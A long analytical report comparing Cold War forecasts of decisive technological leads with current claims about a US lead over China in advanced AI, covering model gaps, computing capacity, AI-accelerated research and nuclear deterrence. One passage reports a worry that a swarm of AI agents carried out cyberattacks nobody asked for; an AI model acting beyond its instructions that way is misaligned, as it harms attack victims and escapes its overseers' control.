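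The threat of these weapons was not enough to make Iraq give way either. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait by the United Nations deadline of 15 January 1991, even with a vastly superior force on its border. In 2003 the United States again defeated Iraq's regular army quickly, but its weapons were much less useful against the insurgency that followed. In both wars the United States could defeat Iraq's army with acceptable losses, which counts as a decisive advantage over a regional power. Neither war showed how well the same weapons would have worked against a major rival.

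### A lead with no starting date

The United States owed this lead to several inventions. It had used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, launched the first satellite of its Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1978 and first flown its stealth fighter in 1981. Few people foresaw how much some of these would matter. In 1977 government auditors criticised the plan for GPS because its military users had not formally established that they needed it.

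Much of the progress came from companies selling to civilians. An executive at the defence contractor Westinghouse said that around 1980 no American weapon had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games. The Pentagon planned to spend about $320 million over six years to bring its chips up to the state of the art.

The Soviet Union therefore could not catch up by stealing a single secret. Its engineers could take apart an American chip and learn to make it, but by then American companies would be selling a better one. To keep up, the Soviet Union would have needed a similar industry, with competing suppliers and millions of customers. Countries that did build strong electronics industries could eventually develop similar technology. Lin writes that China studied the American victories over Iraq and adopted many of the same technologies to keep American aircraft carriers away from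 its coast.

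## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of these technologies gave its owner a decisive advantage over a major rival, but the forecasts failed for different reasons. A claim of decisive advantage depends on four predictions: the rival is also trying to build the technology, the lead will last, the leader will have enough usable weapons, and the other side will then yield or lose. The table compares each case with these predictions.

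| Case | Was the rival trying? | Lead: forecast and outcome | Enough usable weapons? | Did the other side yield or lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Not after mid-1942 | Germany thought to be up to three years ahead; it was behind | No | Not tested |
| American atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Yes | CIA expected about eight years; it lasted four | No | Japan yes, Soviet Union no |
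| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–55 | Yes | Soviet lead feared; American lead of 9 or 37 months | Not before 1954 | Not tested |
| Bomber gap, 1954–57 | Partly | Soviet lead feared; none | No | Not tested |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Partly | Soviet lead in numbers feared; only the first test came early | No | No, over Berlin |
| Soviet cybernetics, 1961–66 | Research yes, network no | Soviet advantage feared by 1970; none | Not a weapon | No |
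| Multiple warheads and "window of vulnerability", 1970–87 | Yes, for disputed aims | American lead of four to five years; the "window" never opened | Enough warheads, too little accuracy | Not tested |
| American missile defence, 1983–87 | Mainly on countermeasures | No working shield | No | Disputed |
| Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982–93 | Yes | Japanese lead feared; none | Working machines, few buyers | No |
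| American lead in electronics, 1970s–1991 | Yes, largely by copying | No dated forecast; it outlasted the Soviet Union | Yes | Iraq lost; Soviet Union not tested |

Some claims assumed that the rival was trying to do something it was not. Only Germany had given up on the weapon itself, the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union was trying to build ICBMs in 1958, but it did not try to deploy hundreds of the first model, which the forecast depended on. It also funded research on cybernetics, but not the national network that made the research look dangerous.

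The entry on Berlin is also open to argument. In 1958, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years, Khrushchev told the Western powers to leave West Berlin, but they stayed. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 as a Soviet victory, but the Wall stopped East Germans from leaving and removed no Western troops. Fear of a coming missile gap evidently did not make the United States abandon the city. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the United States still had far more bombers.

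Japan's surrender and Iraq's defeat are the clearest successes in the last column, and neither country could strike back at American cities. It is doubtful that missile defence won the Soviet concessions of 1987, because Soviet leaders made them after their engineers had worked out how to defeat such a defence.

In seven of the ten cases, Americans feared that another country was ahead or soon would be. The other country did lead in something twice, when the Soviet Union flew the first ICBM and when it later had more warheads on its land-based missiles than the United States had. Neither lead enabled it to disarm the United States. Berlin is the only clear case of a government trying to use a feared lead to coerce the United States. The record is therefore much better evidence against the claims that the United States was behind or soon would be than against the belief that a large enough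 lead would be decisive.

### How long the leads lasted

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed six technology races between the superpowers to judge how far ahead of its competitors an AI project might get. He concluded that leads of a few months to a few years are typical. The table lists his figures alongside intervals calculated from the dates of particular events.

| Technology | First | Second | Months | Bostrom's figure |
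|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 or 22 November 1955 | 9 or 37 | 36 |
| ICBM, first full-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 | 4 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 | 4 |
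| Person in space | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 5 May 1961 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple warheads, deployed | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, 1974 or 1975 | About 48–60 | 60 |

The largest disagreement is over the ICBM. The Soviet Union led by 15 months if counted from testing, but Bostrom counts from deployment, which puts the United States ahead by four months. Both are fair descriptions of the race. The other figures also depend on definitions. Podvig dates the first Soviet deployment of multiple warheads to 1974, a year earlier than Bostrom does. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and the United States did not put a person into orbit until February 1962, ten months after the Soviet Union.

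Tables like these don't show how many weapons each side had. America's best opportunity to exploit its atomic lead came after the 49 months ended, when it had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had only a few, but it spent much of that time fighting to a stalemate in Korea.

The tables also leave out races that only one side ran. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, so the length of the American lead can't be measured. China first put a person in space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union, but it was not trying for most of that time, so the gap is weak evidence of how hard the technology was to copy. Computing has no entry because it improved continuously and no single event marks when one country caught up with another.

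Secret leads are missing too, at least until someone reveals them. Bostrom notes that academics discovered two of the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages, in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known of them since the early 1970s. Anyone compiling a table in 1980 would have wrongly credited the academics with the lead.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

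Analysts could not observe Soviet intentions, so they often inferred them from what Soviet factories could make or what Soviet weapons could destroy. Garthoff says in his review for the CIA that they also leaned towards the worst plausible case. They thought an underestimate might lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean preparing more than necessary. Nobody directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Between 1946 and 1952, successive estimates kept placing the worst case about one and a half to two years away.

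The analysts also rarely considered that Soviet plans might be partly a reaction to American ones. According to History News Network, former Soviet officials recalled that their military experts had assumed in every strategic model that NATO would strike first.

Another mistake was to assume that the rival thought as Americans did. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces the bomber gap to this. Analysts presumed that the Soviet Union would build a large intercontinental bomber fleet because the United States had one, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. In 1954 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959. Garthoff points out that the Soviet air force had never practised refuelling in flight, and eventually acquired only about 70 tankers.

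The same habit led Americans to underestimate weapons aimed at other countries. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) argued that they had Soviet priorities backwards, expecting too many missiles that could reach the United States and too few that could reach only Europe. The agencies had been about right on the 1961 force aimed at Europe, but by his account they underestimated the 1963 force by roughly as much as they overestimated the number of ICBMs.

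Some organisations benefited from alarming forecasts. The Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and missiles, regularly gave the highest ones. In June 1961 it still thought the Soviets might have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number they did not reach until 1971. But self-interest cannot fully explain the high forecasts, because the State Department's intelligence office bought no missiles and forecast nearly as many as the Air Force did.

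Lin finds a similar incentive behind inflated promises about American weapons, because programme managers have to compete for money. In 1966 Army Secretary Stanley Resor said that engineers had solved all the major problems of the planned missile defence. The Army completed only one site, which opened in 1975 and closed within months. Such promises can make a claim of decisive advantage seem stronger than it is, because the leader's weapons must both arrive first and work.

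Because of secrecy, people outside the agencies, including RAND's analysts and Eisenhower's critics in the Senate, could not correct these errors. Secrecy also made bluffing easier for rivals. Khrushchev could exaggerate his missile force until American satellites photographed it, and by then his boasts had helped justify a much larger American force.

American forecasters tended to overestimate how many weapons the Soviet Union would build and to expect the first one later than it came. The Soviet atomic bomb came about four years before the date the CIA considered most probable. According to Wohlstetter, American officials found in 1957, before Sputnik, that they had also underestimated how soon the Soviets could test an ICBM. This is probably because a first test requires one project with the ruler's full support, which the Soviet system was good at providing, while a large force requires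 years of production that competes with the country's other needs.

This tendency has exceptions in both directions. The agencies underestimated the number of Soviet medium bombers in the mid-1950s, and they later expected accurate Soviet missiles about ten years too early.

### Threats that Americans underestimated

The cases compared here are a biased sample. "Bomber gap" and "missile gap" are now names for mistakes, and writers who want to warn against alarm often cite them. A search for famous warnings will find false alarms and some correct warnings, but it will miss the threats that nobody warned about, so it cannot show whether governments overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them.

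Wohlstetter tested the common belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 forecasts that American defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971, covering ICBMs, submarine missiles, and heavy and medium bombers. Each forecast gave a range. The midpoint was higher than the actual number only twice, and even the top only nine times. On average, the midpoint was 67 per cent of the actual number for ICBMs and 74 per cent for submarine missiles.

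Those averages make the forecasts look better than they were, because the Soviets had already built or started many of the launchers when the secretaries made them. Wohlstetter roughly corrected for this by counting only later additions. By that measure, the actual increase was about three times the forecast for ICBMs and twice the forecast for submarine missiles.

The New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's conclusion, saying that over twenty years the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the worst case in the intelligence estimates. Wohlstetter has the better evidence on the number of weapons in the 1960s. The Soviet force reached or passed the top of the forecast range 42 times out of 51, and the defence secretary had said that his top figures were higher than any in the intelligence estimates. But the 51 forecasts were not independent. The secretaries made similar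 forecasts each year about the same four kinds of weapon, so one wrong belief about Soviet aims could have produced most of the errors.

Wohlstetter thought forecasters assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with enough missiles to deter an attack. He also thought that embarrassment over the missile gap, which was itself partly a reaction to underestimating Soviet rockets, had pushed forecasters back to underestimating. By his account, secrecy also helped this error persist, since nobody outside the government could systematically compare old forecasts with the results.

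Later forecasts became alarming again. According to Podvig, some intelligence projections put the number of Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union declared about 6,600 for 1990.

The failure to see the threat from the Soviet biological weapons programme was more serious. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. At about the same time, Soviet leaders secretly decided to expand their own programme and use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more effective as weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1972, though the documents are still secret.

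Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites. Western governments learned the full extent of the program only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed an effort ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, but a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory in such images.

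The Soviet programme also rested partly on a false belief about the United States. In the late 1960s the American government planted hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* is about a history of the Soviet effort by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the planting of these hints "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Soviet biologists also stood to gain from the alarm. Their science had fallen behind, and they used its military value to persuade the government to support genetic engineering.

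For almost twenty years, the Soviet Union had a large lead in banned biological weapons, and the United States was not trying to close it. The Soviet Union is not known to have won any concession through this lead. A government cannot coerce anyone with a weapon it keeps secret, and Soviet leaders could not reveal this one without admitting that they had broken the treaty. They also never completed the system for delivering germs by SS-18 missile. The programme is strong evidence that there can be too few alarms as well as too many, but it does not show that a lead is decisive.

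A longer historical period would supply better examples of decisive leads. In an online discussion of Bostrom's argument, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that many local allies had fought for the Spanish. Even if Spanish weapons were a major cause of the victories, the Aztecs and Incas, like Japan and Iraq, could not strike at the attacker's homeland.

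### Did racing keep the leads from being decisive?

Some leads may not have been decisive because the side that was behind worked so hard to catch up. The American atomic monopoly is the best example. If Stalin had not ordered a crash programme, the Soviet Union might still have had no atomic bombs in 1955, when the United States had more than 2,000. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would then have kept refusing American demands. If they would have given in, Stalin was right to be alarmed, and the monopoly looks harmless today only because his programme ended it.

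This argument applies to leads that existed. It is a much weaker defense of the false alarms, because in several of them the rival held back for reasons unrelated to an American response. Germany's leaders turned away from a bomb mainly because it would take too long. In about 1958, well before Kennedy's build-up, Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs. Soviet ministries blocked the computer network without American involvement.

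Governments also do not always race when they see a rival gaining. Wohlstetter found that American spending on strategic forces fell from its 1956–61 peak while the Soviet Union overtook the United States in number of missiles. He added that an exaggerated threat can discourage a response by making it seem futile. McNamara's main argument against a large missile defence was that the Soviets could easily build enough missiles to overcome it.

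Racing does not explain everything about the atomic monopoly either. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin 14 months before its first atomic test, when it had no atomic weapons to retaliate with. It did so partly because the American atomic arsenal was still small and Stalin cared a great deal about Germany. But the Soviet bomb programme did end the monopoly before the American arsenal grew large, so the Cold War is not a test of what a monopoly and a large arsenal could have achieved together.

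## The claim that the first owner of advanced AI will dominate, and the size of the lead

Advocates of an American race for advanced AI expect more from it than most Cold War forecasters expected from any weapon. They imagine a technology that could invent weapons, run factories and direct armies. They differ on how a lead in AI would turn into military power, and estimates of the American lead over China also vary.

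### How the first owner is supposed to win

In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research, improve themselves quickly and reach superintelligence, perhaps within a year. Vast numbers of them would then work on weapons. He asked readers to imagine the military inventions of the twentieth century arriving in less than a decade, so that a country a few years behind would be fighting tanks with horses. A small lead in AI would become a lead of a generation or more in weapons. This would require weapons research to speed up about as much as AI research, even though weapons need physical tests and factories.

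Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes an advantage that would depend at least as much on how many copies of an AI a country could run as on when it built the first one. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, if only a temporary one, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared such AI to a new country of 10 million people, each with the ability of a Nobel laureate in every field, who could speed up science and the economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

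In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It called for multi-year government contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the highest priority for their supplies. The commission explained how to fund the race but not how AGI would bring military dominance. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, which is a generalisation from history. He also made a gap claim, that China was racing towards AGI.

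In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argued that AI improves continuously and has no single threshold that gives its owner a decisive advantage. These are good objections to the commission, which did not explain how a lead in AI would produce domination. Aschenbrenner can answer them, because the superintelligence he describes would also improve factories and logistics.

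### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. They give models from both countries the same tests and find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on that scale. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April 2025, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind.

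Several estimates from 2026 compare American models with Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The leading American models are mostly closed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the American government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek's next major model in the spring. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covered a study by CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave a separate figure for cybersecurity, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reviewed the estimates in December.

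| Source | Period or date | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | From 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and leading closed models | 4–7 |
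| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6–7 |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6–7 |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the rows compare different things. The British institute found that the gap had narrowed after being six to ten months for most of 2025, while CAISI thought it was widening. The newest figures are close to Epoch AI's long-run average. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

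Each figure is also less precise than it looks. Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek-V3.2's score at between 141.0 and 147.2 points. The top of that range would put the model roughly five months behind, and the bottom at least nine.

The size of the lead also depends on the test used. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed" and the two had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Both can be right, since a small difference in score may take months to make up, and a model can lead on one test and trail on others. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped a widely watched coding leaderboard.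 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly level with the best American models in mathematics but well behind in software development, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning.

Developers and governments also have a stake in how large the lead appears. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of the day, while CAISI rated it level with an American model released eight months earlier. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and The Decoder pointed out that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one.

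Release dates also don't show what each side has in its laboratories. American companies often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so a ChinaTalk writer would add about two months to Epoch AI's average gap. But a security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models too, and that the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

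Even with these faults, the evidence is far better than it was for the missile gap, because anyone can download a leading Chinese model and test it. The remaining errors are measured in months. But the figure compares only the quality of each side's best model. It doesn't measure how many copies a country can run, what its companies and armed forces do with them, or how long the trailing country would take to catch up if it could no longer learn from the leader.

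### The gap in computing capacity

The American lead in computing capacity is much larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

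Two sites can't represent the computing capacity of two whole countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American advantage at 9 to 1. ChinaTalk put it at 16 to 1 for the leading companies alone, even counting the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

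The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes, estimated from past progress that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give American companies a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. The institute thinks Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. That would leave a lead close to the measured seven months, but the institute had little direct evidence of how much distillation helps.

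If the estimate is roughly right, the lead depends partly on how quickly China can follow. Chinese companies also benefit from published research, cheaper second-hand training data and theft. ChinaTalk's author concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, and that an American slowdown would therefore slow China too. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them.

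Parrack thinks the American advantage in computing power matters more than the number of months by which American models lead. Even if Chinese models were as good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or in the armed forces. Having a capable model differs from being able to run many copies of it, much as a first atomic test differs from a stockpile. Parrack warns that China could erase the lead in models overnight by stealing them, but it would still need chips to run them.

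### What China is trying to do

In autumn 2026 an article in Foreign Policy compared American thinking about Chinese AI with the missile gap, according to a summary by the Azerbaijani news site Minval. The article argued that Washington now risked a more basic mistake than miscounting missiles, because it judges the race by how advanced each side's models are, while Beijing judges its own success by how widely people and companies use AI. Vagle also makes the missile-gap comparison, but accuses Americans of misreading China's capabilities rather than its aims.

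Chinese policy documents support the Foreign Policy article. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear what the percentages measure. In January 2026 the government said it wanted 1,000 industrial AI agents and 1,000 model factories or other businesses by 2027. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in a year, more than the rest of the world combined.

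China also promotes its models abroad. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing favours cheap, open-weight models that other countries will adopt, because it thinks the country with the best model may not be the dominant power. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai and promised to provide AI as an "international public good" (The Straits Times, *As the US ups the stakes on AI*).

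Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* described China's approach in November 2025 as "fast follow". China would accept models one or two years behind America's while it spent a decade catching up in chips and put its weaker AI into robots, drones and missile targeting. The essay inferred that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not accept such a lag.

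Other evidence shows that China does want to lead. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and according to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from that plan. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Xi was investing heavily to make China self-sufficient at every stage, from chips to models.

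China's 2017 plan to lead in AI is weak evidence of a race for superintelligence, the technology Aschenbrenner has in mind. A country can lead in AI without being the first to build superintelligence. It might lead in exports, patents or factory robots, and China already leads in some of these. CIA analysts drew a similarly weak inference about Soviet cybernetics in the 1960s.

An emphasis on wide use is not conclusive evidence either, because a country short of chips has to make the best of weaker models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' behaviour to both industry constraints and government policy. Their use of rented foreign chips suggests they would build more capable models if they could.

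China's response to an American offer of chips is more revealing. The Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's advanced H200 chip, but The Cipher Brief reported that Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing was steering the companies away to protect domestic chipmakers. A government in a hurry to build the most capable model would probably have taken the chips, but one that wanted to lead in ten years without depending on American suppliers might well refuse them. China is clearly building a strong AI industry and hopes to lead by some definition. None of this evidence shows a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, though China's leaders could still order one.

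### How long armed forces take to use a new model

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models is practically meaningless on the battlefield, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. It gives no measured average for that delay, but its examples are convincing. Most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through remote data centres, so it can't build them into weapons. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but it was still at an early stage.

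A former defence official told The Cipher Brief that the main obstacle is getting from a prototype to something commanders trust. That requires reliable data, secure computers, clear rules about who may authorise what, and links to old equipment not designed for AI. A better model solves few of these problems by itself. China faces the same delay, although according to the same article it can direct its technology companies towards military work more easily.

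The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 suggests that cheap technology may also reduce the value of a lead. Scharre (2026), in *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future"), argues that drones and AI are spreading too widely for the United States to keep the kind of advantage that stealth and guided weapons once gave it. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days and controlled the air. Iran still fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz. This is good evidence that the stronger side can fail to get what it wants. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, since much of the damage came from missiles and drones that did not need it.

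Cyberattacks are an important exception to the slow pace of absorption, because a new model can help an attacker as soon as it is available. Bogaart and colleagues reported a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A six-month lead in such work could matter a great deal to defenders who have to repair the flaws first. But breaking into computers is much less than defeating a major rival, and open-weight models soon give many other attackers the same ability.

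Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would shorten the delay by designing the new systems and planning how to introduce them. It might, but commanders would still have to trust it with their forces before it had been tested in war.

### How large a lead would be enough

In September 2026 Amodei changed what he wanted from the lead, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed outside evaluators in every leading company, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. But he wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would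 pull ahead.

Amodei's essay treats the lead over China as the most time that democracies can gain by slowing down. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the measured lead is six or seven months, or perhaps nine with unreleased models included. By his rule, democracies could gain a full year only if they widened the lead, China agreed to slow down, or China slowed anyway because it had less to copy.

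Others use the same figure to argue for the opposite policy. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a diplomatic reason for wanting a lead, telling reporters that China was willing to hold useful talks about AI because the United States was ahead.

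When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, they seemed to imply that more was always better. She thinks the size of the lead matters less than a fear of losing, which people support with selected Chinese strengths. They cite China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and power can't replace missing chips. They also cite several prominent researchers who have gone home to China, but of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian warns that if nobody says how large a lead is enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down.

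The length of lead a country needs can be estimated, but it depends on what the lead is for. A lead meant to protect computers against attacks by the next generation of models has to last long enough for defenders to find and repair the flaws, which might take months. A lead meant to defeat or coerce a major rival has to last longer than the armed forces need to turn the new models into usable weapons. If that takes years, a lead of seven months is far too short for either the United States or China.

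## Whether the Cold War record carries over to AI

No Cold War case suggests that a country could dominate a major rival with a lead of about seven months, which is how far American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones. But bombs and missiles may be a poor guide to a technology that can do research, spreads by copying and might escape its owner's control. Some of these differences make decisive advantage more likely than in the Cold War, and others make it less likely.

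### Could a lead in AI grow by itself?

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, whereas an atomic bomb was no help in designing a better one. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a small lead could become a large one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagined 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. They wrote that even if these copies made AI research overall only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

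Suppose the leader reaches that speed seven months before its rival. In those seven months it makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in 70. Once the rival speeds up too, it is still seven months behind, but the difference between the two sides' systems is ten times what it was. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the gap in months stays the same.

The evidence that this has begun is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research AI itself performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.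 Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for such estimates, and that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

AI can lead a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster, because the steps that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole process, a principle known as Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude writes code faster than people at Anthropic can review it, so review now holds up the rest. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly.

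Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google Announces Self-Improving AI. The Company's Own Report Sees No Speed-up"), gives the details. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed work by people. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen 30 per cent faster since April (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before), but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepMind's Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

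About six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement for the faster pace of its model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He did not say how large the effect was, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). His statement and the October report could both be true, since the effect may have grown or may have been too small for the October figures to confirm. But the October report gave numbers, and Kavukcuoglu has a reason to advertise rapid progress because his company competes for customers.

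METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the assessment did not settle how much AI is speeding up that research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The public evidence shows that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, but it does not yet show a speed-up close to tenfold.

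### Could AI defeat a secure second strike?

To gain a decisive advantage over China or Russia, a country would also have to overcome their nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions that superintelligence must meet to provide such an advantage. It must increase military power very rapidly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, or see where it was heading and interfere. It must also remove a nuclear-armed rival's ability to threaten retaliation. The United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union in 1948, even though the Soviets had no atomic bombs.

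Hendrycks and colleagues suggest how AI might overcome the obstacle. New sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal missile submarines. AI might also locate mobile missile launchers, or design a defence able to stop every missile that survived a first strike. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, works through the submarine example as an illustration rather than a prediction. If AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress. By then, the US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its planned Columbia-class submarines, which it expects to use for decades.

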